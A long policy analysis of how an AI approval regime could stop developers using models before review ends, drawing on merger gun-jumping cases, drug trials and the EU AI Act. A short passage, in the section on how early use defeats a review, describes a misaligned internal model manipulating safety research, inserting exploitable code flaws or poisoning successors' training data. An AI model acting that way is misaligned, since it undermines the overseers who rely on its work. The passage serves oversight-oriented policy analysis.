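# Preventing partial use of an AI system before regulatory review is complete

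## What early use does to a review that has not finished

An approval regime for artificial intelligence forbids a developer to deploy an AI system until a regulator has cleared it. The developer usually has a working system before the review starts, so it can begin using the system while the regulator is still deciding, a problem familiar from merger law and drug law. It might give the system to its own engineers, open it to a few business partners, or sell access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model without receiving the model itself. Partial implementation means carrying out some of what needs approval before the approval arrives. A standstill obligation is the duty to refrain from this while the review is pending.

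### The stages of a release

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy can run the model. After training, more people use the model over time, and the developer becomes less able to reverse its decisions.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can take back after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers running the training | The weights, which it can delete or lock away |
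| Evaluation | Staff testers and invited outsiders | The weights and the testers' access |
| Staff use | Employees in their ordinary work | Future access; code already written with the model remains |
| Use in building a successor | Research staff, or the model working largely alone | Little, once a later model has learned from its outputs |
| Partner access | Selected outside organisations | Future access; partners keep the outputs |
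| Paid API | Any customer the developer accepts | Future access, at the price of breaking customers' products |
| General release | The public | Future access, with far more people to cut off |
| Publication of weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing |

Some developers use their models before development is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. It also cites OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A review that starts when the developer declares a model finished may therefore start after staff have already used it a good deal.

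Researchers also define internal use differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, once the system is performing tasks and generating value there. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use it. The second definition looks safer for a drafter, because under the first a developer could take a model out of the internal category by giving one customer access.

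### Approval, notification and disclosure

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A duty to notify is less demanding, since the company only has to tell the regulator what it intends to do and can then proceed, sometimes after a fixed wait. A duty to disclose requires only that the company provide information, possibly after it has acted.

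American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, mainly require disclosure. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 also covers use inside the company. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly calls for a description of how a developer has used a model, including to develop other models. None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's consent before its staff start using a new model, and a quarterly summary can reach the state months after the use it describes.

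Kwon and Casper trace the gap to assumptions carried over from product regulation: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. Their clearest example is the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would direct evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which can arise inside a company as easily as outside it, but Kwon and Casper read its enforcement as applying only to systems released externally.

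Early use weakens an approval rule much more than a disclosure rule. The developer can still afterward report what it did, but an approval rule is useful because it lets the regulator refuse before use begins.

### How early use defeats a review

A product used before its review is finished can harm people before the regulator reaches a decision. US drug approval grew out of a case of this kind, which Salvador retells. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poisonous solvent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the stock, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence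 of safety before selling a new drug. If firms had been allowed to sell during the review, buyers would have faced the same danger until it ended.

With AI, the version in early use may be more dangerous than the version under review. Kwon and Casper note that developers often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have access that customers' chatbots lack, such as permission to edit experimental code or launch training runs. A regulator who tests the public version, with its filters and refusals, therefore sees only some of the risks staff are exposed to. Charnock and colleagues say a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors. These are possible harms, not past ones, but by September 2026 incidents during testing had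 become common enough for a coalition to ask the Senate, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

Some early steps have effects that remain even if the regulator later refuses approval, and copying a model's weights is the clearest example. Salvador explains that the weights amount to a single computer file, and that obtaining it is functionally equivalent to having trained the model. Although the FDA could track down gallons of a drug, no agency can be sure of finding every copy of a file. Publishing the weights makes this loss of control certain, but theft can cause it at any stage after training, even before anyone has used the model. A rule that requires approval only for use doesn't prevent such theft, so Salvador wants developers to get approval, with security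 conditions, before training begins.

A model's outputs are harder to trace than its weights. If a developer uses model A to write training data for model B, and the regulator then rejects A, the developer can switch A off and still keep what B learned from it. The developer could retrain B without the tainted data, but it would have to know which data those were and pay for the training again. Kwon and Casper argue more broadly that internal use affects later releases, because a company that uses its best system to speed up research has shaped its next products before any outsider sees them. The gain in speed may be large. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using a preview version of Mythos. If the regulator rejected the system months later, the company would keep that head start.

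Customers' dependence on a system also makes early use hard to reverse, for economic rather than technical reasons. A developer can close an API in minutes, but a hospital or bank that has rebuilt a process around it needs longer to restore the old one. Withdrawing the system may itself cause harm, which the regulator has to weigh.

Early use puts pressure on the reviewer. Refusing approval on the first day of a review delays a launch, but refusing it two months into a rollout means cutting off partners, breaking products and writing off money already spent. Everyone who would lose out has a reason to lobby against the decision. There is little direct evidence of this effect in AI. Salvador cites a 2024 report that OpenAI pressed its own safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. Those reviewers were employees, and the date alone was enough to put them under pressure. Salvador's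 other example is Boeing, which in 2014 persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to exempt the 737 MAX from a certification requirement. This shows a regulator giving way to an applicant, but not that early use was the cause.

Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI* (2024), observed that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable firm has strong reasons to behave well with the regulator that will judge its next application. Salvador thinks the same holds for AI, where newer models quickly overtake the leading ones, and expects firms to evade regulation only in extraordinary circumstances. But Salvador also expects the temptation to deploy secretly inside the firm to be greatest when immensely valuable AI seems imminent. If so, the need to stay on good terms with the regulator restrains firms least in the cases that approval regimes are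 meant to address.

### What a total ban would cost the reviewer

A regulator cannot judge a system that nobody has run. Salvador concedes that even rigorous testing misses problems that appear only with widespread use in new situations, so his scheme continues evaluations after approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation developed around large samples and well-defined risks, and that AI fits this model poorly. The FDA can draw on more than a century of regulatory practice when it estimates how often a drug will damage the heart, but nobody has a comparable record for a newly trained AI model.

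Rare failures may appear only after a great deal of use. If a model fails dangerously at random, on average once in every 100,000 tasks, testers who run 10,000 representative tasks have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. They would need to run about 300,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The calculation overstates the testers' chances, because it assumes that their tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way under test.

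A standstill obligation that stopped all running of the model would leave the regulator with less evidence, and it might then approve a bad system or refuse a good one. But this justifies only use that someone records and the regulator can inspect. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found others when Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to non-public versions of their safety filters. None of this work depended on selling the model. For evidence that needs scale, Salvador suggests a "sandbox", a secure test environment in which regulators could collect behavioural data in bulk. Paid early access produces useful evidence only if the developer monitors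 it well and hands over the results, and it also creates customers who will later object to a refusal.

### Three older bodies of rules

Merger control is the review of company takeovers by competition authorities. In the United States and the European Union, companies in a large deal must generally wait for clearance before combining, and lawyers call a breach gun-jumping. Merger control is useful here because it distinguishes preparing for a deal from carrying it out.

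A drug company can give people an unapproved drug in a clinical trial, under a plan it has first submitted to the FDA. The agency can delay or suspend all or part of the trial through a clinical hold. Trials are a working model of early use that a regulator permits because the use generates the evidence for the final decision.

US export control law treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule helps control access by individuals, including employees, because it can apply even when nothing has crossed a border.

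### The 2024 proposals and what came after

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined how well FDA-style approval regulation would carry over from medicine to AI, and Salvador then drew up a detailed scheme based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Under this scheme, a developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for legal deployment and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After the experiments, a successful applicant would receive a "model deployment card" stating the conditions of permitted use, and all other deployment would be illegal.

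That last provision would outlaw unapproved staff use, but Salvador was less confident that it would prevent it in practice. He graded each obstacle to the scheme as shallow, deep or blurry. He rated secret training as shallow, since only a few data centres can train a frontier model and regulators can watch them. He rated unsanctioned deployment, including a covert copy run for the firm's own engineers, as deep, meaning that approval regulation would need significant further work to succeed.

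When Salvador wrote, the only federal measures specific to frontier models were reporting requirements in an executive order, and no existing model was large enough to trigger them. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to run an approval regime, and warned that ordinary administrative procedure might be too slow for AI. For their analysis, they placed the gates at training, release of weights and API access, which puts staff use between the first gate and the other two.

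Federal policy stayed formally voluntary in 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaimed any mandatory licensing in June, the same month as the government's order on Anthropic's models. Pressure for binding rules grew in September. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements, including evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators sought to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

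The White House and six companies agreed on a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since committed to hiring outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An audit may uncover early use, but under the commitment no regulator makes a decision that early use could pre-empt.

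Government approval of AI models is again before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which in their view formalises what the Trump administration already does in effect. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also calls for independent testing before systems are "used or deployed". According to its summary, no federal law yet requires a risk evaluation before release.

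Only the last two expressly extend testing to use before release. Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the draft would rely on emergency halting orders, which the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue almost immediately.

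## Deciding which steps count as partial implementation

A developer waiting for clearance will still hire support staff, write documentation and talk to customers. Few developers could comply with a standstill obligation that covered all of that, but one that covered only the public launch would let them do nearly everything else before clearance. Merger control has the most developed case law on where to draw the line, because companies that have agreed to combine also want to start before they are cleared.

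### The American waiting period

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR), the parties to a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing the deal. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) that the wait lets the agencies decide whether to challenge a deal while the companies are still separate, which avoids the difficulty of breaking up a completed merger. The deal doesn't need the agencies' approval. If they do nothing, the companies can close when the waiting period ends (initially 30 days for most deals), but until then they are under a standstill obligation like any other.

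A buyer breaches the ban on implementing a merger early if it takes "beneficial ownership" of the target before regulatory review is complete. Beneficial ownership is the substance of ownership, whoever holds the legal title. Signs of it include who gains or loses when the business changes in value and who decides how to run it. No single sign is decisive, and a buyer can acquire beneficial ownership through a contract that lets it make enough of the business's decisions.

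According to the FTC, this happened after Verdun Oil agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy, another crude oil producer, for $1.4 billion. Verdun shared management with a third producer, XCL Resources. According to the complaint, as summarized in Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal*, EP almost immediately let XCL and Verdun take control of significant parts of its day-to-day business. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty from 2021 Deal* reports that the buyers used consent rights in the merger agreement and coordinated sales and strategic planning with EP. In its Federal Register notice, the government treats this as a transfer of beneficial ownership during the waiting period, although the sale had not closed.

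The three companies settled in January 2025 for a total of $5.68 million, a record for gun-jumping. EP, the company being controlled, paid half of it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). The settlement also required the companies to appoint a compliance officer, train staff every year and use "clean teams" in some future deals. A clean team is a small group that may see a competitor's sensitive information but has no part in commercial decisions.

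Flakeboard, a maker of wood panels, took a step in 2014 that would have been harder to reverse. It had agreed to buy several mills from a competitor, SierraPine. The Justice Department alleged that, before the waiting period ended, the two companies arranged for SierraPine to close its mill in Springfield, Oregon, and steer the mill's customers to Flakeboard. The companies dropped the deal because of the department's concerns about competition, but by then the mill had closed and Flakeboard had gained customers. They settled the allegations for $3.8 million in civil penalties, and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million in profits.

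These American cases were settled, so they show only what the agencies were willing to allege and what the companies preferred to pay rather than contest. The European cases are a better source for a test because judges developed it in contested litigation.

### The European standstill

Article 7(1) of the EU Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2004) bars companies from implementing a merger above certain turnover thresholds until they have notified the European Commission and the Commission has declared the merger compatible with the common market. Without a decision, the merger is presumed cleared only if the Commission misses its deadline.

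The Regulation does not define "implement". The courts have based a definition on Article 3, under which the Commission reviews lasting changes of control over a company. Control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over the company, through shares, contracts or any other means, so a buyer can have control without having used it.

Article 7(2) makes an exception for public bids and for shares bought on an exchange from various sellers. The buyer can complete these purchases before clearance if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote the shares. If it needs to vote to protect the value of its investment, it has to get permission first.

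### A step has to contribute to the change of control

In November 2013 the Danish member firms of the accounting network KPMG agreed to merge with Ernst & Young (EY). The next day they gave notice to leave KPMG International, through which the network's independent firms cooperated. The Danish competition authority cleared the merger in May 2014, subject to commitments, but in December it found that the firms had broken Denmark's standstill obligation, which follows Article 7, by giving notice before clearance. EY challenged the finding, and the Danish court referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

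The Court ruled in 2018 that an early step counts as implementing a merger only if it helps, wholly or partly, to bring about the change of control, whether legally or in practice (reproduced in Lexxion's *2018:371 Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet*). Leaving the old network did not meet this test, so on the Court's reading it was not a breach. *EU Merger Control Standstill Obligation* (Winckler and Hallsdottir, 2018) explains that KPMG Denmark was independent of EY before the notice and remained so afterward. The merger agreement had provided for the withdrawal, and KPMG Denmark would probably not have left otherwise, but leaving gave EY no influence over it.

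The Danish court had also asked whether it mattered that the notice had affected the market, which the Court considered largely irrelevant. The regulator assesses market effects in its main review, and a step with no effect on the market may still help to transfer control. Neither the absence of harm nor a reaction from competitors or customers is therefore enough to decide whether an early step counts as partial implementation.

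The Court said in its judgment that transactions "not necessary" to achieve a change of control fall outside Article 7, because they have no "direct functional link" with the merger. This statement later caused problems. Freshfields' *EY / KPMG* (2018) repeated it as part of the general test, which would let a buyer exert many kinds of early influence over a target, as long as it could have completed the purchase without doing so.

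### Influence before closing

The telecoms group Altice later tried roughly that argument. On 9 December 2014 it signed a contract to buy the telecoms operator PT Portugal from the Brazilian company Oi. It had told the Commission of its plans in October. It formally notified the Commission of the deal in February 2015 and received clearance on 20 April, on condition that it sell two Portuguese subsidiaries. Oi transferred the shares only after clearance. In 2018 the Commission still fined Altice €62.25 million for implementing the merger before notification and another €62.25 million for implementing it before clearance.

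The Commission's case began with the sale contract, which from the day of signing required Oi to get Altice's written consent for a wide range of PT Portugal's decisions. The law firm White & Case lists business operations, pricing and management structure among them, and notes that the monetary thresholds were low enough to catch many contracts. The Commission also found seven cases in which Altice actually intervened. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, mentions a campaign for mobile services, the renewal of a distribution agreement and a video-on-demand contract. PT Portugal also gave Altice sensitive information on matters such as profit margins, with no clean team to restrict who saw it. The Commission treated these exchanges as supporting evidence that Altice was exercising influence, not as a breach in themselves.

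Altice took the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c Commission européenne* (2023) rejected all its main arguments about implementation:

- **The shares had not moved.** The Court replied that any partial implementation falls under Article 7. If companies could reach the same result through a series of partial steps, the Commission would no longer be reviewing mergers in advance.
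- **The contract terms lasted only a few months.** They ran for four months and 11 days. What has to last is the change of control, and a temporary step can contribute to it.
- **The terms were not necessary for the takeover.** The Court said Altice had misread *Ernst & Young*. The remark about necessary steps concerned when several linked transactions form a single merger, and a step can contribute to a change of control without being necessary for it.
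- **The Commission would have had nothing to undo.** Altice pointed out that Oi still owned all the shares, so there was no merger to dissolve if the Commission had refused. The Court held that the power to dissolve a merger does not define what counts as implementing one.
- **Altice could not actually block anything.** If Oi ignored the consent requirement, its decision would stand and Altice could only claim compensation. For the Court, a contractual duty to get consent, backed by compensation, was enough to give Altice decisive influence.

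Altice had also said that the law was unclear. The Court answered that a diligent company in doubt should consult the Commission. Collins (2023), the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, was more critical in his opinion in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*. He pointed to documents showing that advisers had warned Altice of the risk of gun-jumping, and he called its claim that this was normal practice "worrying".

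The Court of Justice did reduce the fine for late notification to €52,912,500, after the General Court, the lower EU court, had already cut it to €56,025,000. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun Jumping Violation* (2023) explains that failure to notify is an instantaneous breach, whereas a breach of the standstill continues over time, and that Altice had approached the Commission early. The full standstill fine remained, so Altice owed a total of about €115.2 million in fines over a merger the Commission had approved.

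A pending case may extend the idea of influence beyond contracts. Vivendi, a French media group, notified the Commission of its purchase of the publishing and media company Lagardère in October 2022 and received conditional clearance in June 2023. The Commission opened a gun-jumping investigation the following month, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU General Court Confirms Antitrust Information-Gathering Powers May Extend to Personal Information*. The conduct under investigation apparently includes editorial decisions, programme scheduling and hiring. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026) says that a buyer can exercise decisive influence informally, and that what counts as decisive depends on the industry. The Commission issued charges in July 2025 and supplemented them a year later with what it called significant new evidence,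 according to Euronext's *Vivendi hit with additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026). The case shows the kind of conduct the Commission is prepared to pursue, but the Commission had not reached a decision by then, so the law on informal influence is still unsettled.

### Deals split into steps

Canon tried to comply with the standstill by leaving the voting shares with an interim owner. In 2016 Toshiba needed money quickly, and Canon wanted to buy its medical equipment business, Toshiba Medical Systems. The companies used a newly created company, MS Holding, as the interim owner. *Judgment of the General Court in case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) records that MS Holding acquired voting shares in the business for about €800. Canon paid Toshiba about $6.1 billion straight away, according to another JD Supra analysis, and obtained options to take over the voting shares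 later. It exercised them once the competition authorities had cleared the deal.

On paper, Canon did not control the business during the review, but the Commission fined it €28 million, and the General Court upheld the fine in May 2022. The first step had no independent purpose, since the interim owner paid only €800 for a business worth billions and was clearly holding it for someone else. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022) conclude in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* that such structures are unlawful in the EU unless the Commission expressly permits them. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), when several interdependent steps make up one merger, the parties need clearance before the first.

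Companies can also split a deal to stay below the size that requires notification. The FTC alleged that Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech did this when Edwards bought JC Medical, a medical device maker, from Genesis. The transaction combined the purchase with an investment in JC Medical's parent. Neither part alone reached the HSR threshold, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Secures Largest Penalty to Date for HSR Violation*. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* adds that the FTC considered the structure intentional. In July 2026 the companies agreed to pay $12 million, including $10 million from Edwards.

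The EU rule on turnover lets the regulator add up transactions without proving intention, which takes time and documents. If the same buyer acquires parts of a business from the same seller in several transactions within two years, Article 5(2) of the Merger Regulation treats them as one merger, dated to the last transaction.

### Permitted preparation and the EU derogation

Companies can still do a lot before the review is complete. They can sign the merger agreement, and normally do so before they notify the regulator. They can plan how to combine their offices or computer systems, as long as each continues to run its own business. They can end old commitments, as KPMG Denmark did. A buyer can also insist on contract terms that stop the seller from stripping or damaging the business before closing.

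In *Altice* the judges considered whether the consent rights served exclusively to preserve PT Portugal's value or went beyond what that purpose required. A right to veto the sale of the company's main network would probably pass, but a right to veto small contracts did not, and Altice offered no evidence that such contracts threatened the business. The Court left room for justifications other than preserving value, but it also accepted that "ancillary" and "preparatory" measures are not automatically exempt, so a company can't settle the matter by giving a measure one of those labels.

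For anything beyond preparation, the parties can ask for a derogation under Article 7(3), which is permission to take a stated step before clearance, and they must give reasons. The Commission weighs, among other things, the harm that delay would cause the companies or third parties against the threat the merger poses to competition, and it can attach conditions. For example, if a failing airline will run out of cash before the review ends, the Commission could let the buyer lend it money and keep its aircraft flying, but forbid the buyer to change its routes or fares.

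The derogation makes a strict standstill easier to defend, because a company with an urgent case can ask the regulator for permission to act early. Canon could have asked the Commission for one on grounds such as Toshiba's need for cash. A derogation also requires the regulator to assess the step beforehand, whereas without one the company judges for itself whether the step is harmless and the regulator finds out afterward, if at all.

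### The test restated for AI

The equivalent question for AI is whether a step delivers part of what approval is meant to control, which depends on the statute. If the statute covers only release to the public, a developer's staff can use the model for years without partially implementing anything. Kwon and Casper found this gap in the federal bill of 2025. The examples below assume a broader statute, under which a developer needs approval before anyone, including the developer, uses a new model for real work.

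Most of the arguments that Altice lost have close equivalents in a model release. A developer might say that its early access program was temporary, that it could revoke every account, or that it could have launched without the program. None of these arguments would rule out partial implementation, because the partners had part of the model's service while they had access. The developer would have pre-empted the review even if no harm resulted, though harm should affect the penalty and the final decision on the model.

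| Activity during review | Preparation | Partial implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Setting prices, hiring support staff, reserving computing capacity | Using the model to do the company's launch work |
| Safety testing | Running tests and keeping the outputs as evidence | Putting the outputs into products, research or training data |
| Signing customers | A contract that takes effect on clearance | A contract that grants access now |
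| Building integrations | Writing software against a specification or an approved model | Connecting the software to the model under review |
| Serving live traffic | Testing server capacity with an approved model | Answering any real request with the model under review |

Safety testing is difficult to classify because every test involves running the model. Merger control helps only partly, since the Commission can assess a merger from documents and market data without letting the companies combine. An AI statute needs an explicit exception for testing, and the "exclusively" standard from *Altice* is a reasonable way to limit it. For example, if engineers ask the model to find faults in the company's own software, record how well it does and discard its patches, they have run a test. But if they install the patches, the company has received useful work, and this should count as partial implementation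 even if the company calls it a test.

This would sometimes be a problem. The model may find a serious security hole, and the developer should not have to leave it open just to keep the experiment clean. A standing exception for urgent security repairs, with a report to the regulator afterward, seems better than defining testing loosely enough to include all useful work.

Signing customers is mostly harmless for the same reason that signing a merger agreement is. The contract matters only if it gives the customer something before clearance. A right to terminate or a refund if the regulator refuses would keep the contract conditional in practice as well as on paper. Nonrefundable prepayment is more troublesome. The contribution test does not obviously cover it, because the customer has not used the model, but a large group of customers who have already paid will want the regulator to approve.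 In *Canon*, the payment came together with a transfer of ownership to an interim buyer, so the case doesn't settle how to treat payment alone.

The contribution test has the same weakness when a customer gives up its old system. Suppose a hospital cancels its existing software because it expects the new model in March. Like KPMG Denmark, it has ended an old relationship before entering the new one. Under *Ernst & Young* that is preparation, even though the hospital will be in difficulty if the regulator refuses clearance. *Flakeboard* is different because the buyer received the closed mill's customers. Winckler and Hallsdottir note that the EU's separate ban on anticompetitive agreements can still apply to steps outside the standstill. An AI statute would also need a separate provision, such as a ban on contracts that require customers to retire a working system before clearance.

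Integrations usually need less access than developers and partners would like. A partner can write nearly all of its software against a published specification, using prerecorded responses or an older model in place of the new one. When the partner wants to know how the new model behaves in its product, the developer could run a fixed set of examples the partner has invented and report the errors and response times. This resembles a clean team, because the partner learns what it needs to plan without the outputs entering its business. Altice's information exchanges are a warning against relying on this too heavily, because steady access to inside information can be evidence that the relationship has already begun. The risk is greater with AI because a large file of model outputs is part of the product, and the partner could use it to train another model.

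Answering live customer requests is the easiest step to classify. It counts as partial implementation even if the model answers only 1 per cent of requests, free of charge and under the name "preview", because those customers are already using the model in the way that approval is meant to control. "Shadow" operation, in which the new model receives copies of real requests but customers get only the old model's answers, is harder to classify. It provides realistic evidence, and it could count as testing if the new model can't take actions and the developer lets only the evaluators see its answers. Customers' consent to this use of their data is a separate legal matter.

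*Canon* and the Edwards settlement matter most for attempts to divide up a release. If a developer transfers its model to an affiliate or a friendly cloud company, which serves the developer's customers, the regulator should treat the whole arrangement as one deployment. Numerical limits should likewise apply to related pilots as a group. Otherwise, if a statute exempts pilots with fewer than 100 users, a developer could run 12 pilots with 90 users each and reach 1,080 people without seeking approval. Under a rule modelled on Article 5(2), the regulator would add together all pilots of the same model, or of close variants, over a set period, without having to prove that the developer had divided them on purpose.

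A derogation for AI could follow Article 7(3) closely. The developer would name the users, the task, the duration and the harm that waiting would cause, and the regulator would set conditions. But the EU rule that lets companies apply even after the transaction seems less suitable for AI. It may be tolerable for mergers because the Commission can order the businesses to stay apart, as it did after the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail without clearance. A developer can't recover information that a model has already given its users, so an AI regulator should grant derogations only in advance, except in emergencies.

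### Where the analogy fails

In a merger, control changes at a particular moment, and judges can assess an earlier step by whether it contributes to that change. An AI model may have no equivalent moment, because some developers might use it only internally, to write code and train successors, and never release it. A statute that defines partial implementation as a step toward release would not cover these developers, however much work their models do. The statute therefore has to name the uses that need approval whether or not a release is planned.

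Mergers also start from a different position, because the buyer has no control over the target beforehand. The Court can therefore sensibly treat even the possibility of decisive influence as a breach. The developer of a model has complete control from the day training ends, so if the possibility of use counted, every developer would be in breach before it could apply. The *Altice* standard does work for outsiders. A partner with a working account can use the model, and it shouldn't matter whether it has sent a request yet. For the developer's own staff, a regulator needs either evidence of actual use or a rule about who may hold an account.

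A company also stays recognisably the same while it is under review. PT Portugal on the day of clearance was the same business that Altice had notified two months earlier. An AI developer, by contrast, may retrain or adjust its model every week, so its staff may be using a later version than the one the regulator is examining. The developer could then correctly say that nobody is using the reviewed model. To prevent this, the standstill rule has to cover later versions derived from the notified model, or require a new notification once the changes pass a stated limit.

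A merger involves at least two companies, and their contracts and correspondence can serve as evidence. Even so, the Commission learned from the press about a meeting between Altice and PT Portugal executives, and it spent almost three years in court defending its demands for documents from Vivendi and Lagardère. When a developer's staff use its own model, there may be no second company or contract, and the main evidence will be the developer's access logs, if it keeps them.

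## Choosing the event that requires approval

A standstill obligation has to specify which event requires approval. The examples drawn from merger control assumed a broad definition that included staff use. The main AI laws are much narrower. Most impose duties when a model reaches somebody outside the company, and most of those duties are to publish or report something, so the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. A drafter who borrows a definition from one of these laws may leave a gap that does little harm in a disclosure rule but can defeat an approval rule.

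### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act of 2024 takes its two main events from product-safety law. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and runs it only on its own applicants has therefore put it into service.

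The words "for own use" provide only a limited trigger for internal use because they apply to AI systems with an intended purpose, not to the general-purpose models underneath. The Act's main pre-use duties also apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit or border control. Those categories do not include an AI company's staff using an unreleased model to write code or run experiments.

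The Act's preamble treats general-purpose models differently. A developer that builds its model into a product it sells has placed the model on the market. The model duties do not apply if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exemption covers an unreleased model that writes much of a company's commercial software. The company could call that an internal process, but a regulator could answer that the product depends on it.

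The Act also excludes systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. But the pre-market exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For most listed high-risk uses, a company needs a national authority to approve its plan for such a test outside a regulatory sandbox, though the plan can count as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring approval for early use, and it doesn't cover ordinary use by an AI developer's staff.

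Under the EU AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before release. An outside certification body must assess some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models don't need approval to release them. If training uses more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but it can release the model without waiting for a decision.

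The model duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package, moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show compliance, also covers use inside the company. Signatories undertake to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the developer itself decides whether internal use can continue. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before placing it on the market, but that deadline never arrives for a model the company uses internally and never markets.

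### China's rules for public services

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. This is formally a filing duty, but officials decide in practice which services may launch, so it works as an approval requirement.

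A service can be in use for months before it counts as public. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone at the end of August, once the authorities had cleared it. The measures had taken effect only two weeks before the full release, so the earlier trial did not breach them. But if a rule requires approval only for services offered to the public, its drafter has to decide how many invited users count as the public. Such a rule also misses a model that a company sells only to other businesses for their internal work.

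### The American state laws and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

California's definition of deployment has become the American template. *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", except when the "primary purpose" is "developing or evaluating" the model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, so it can post the report and open the API at the same time.

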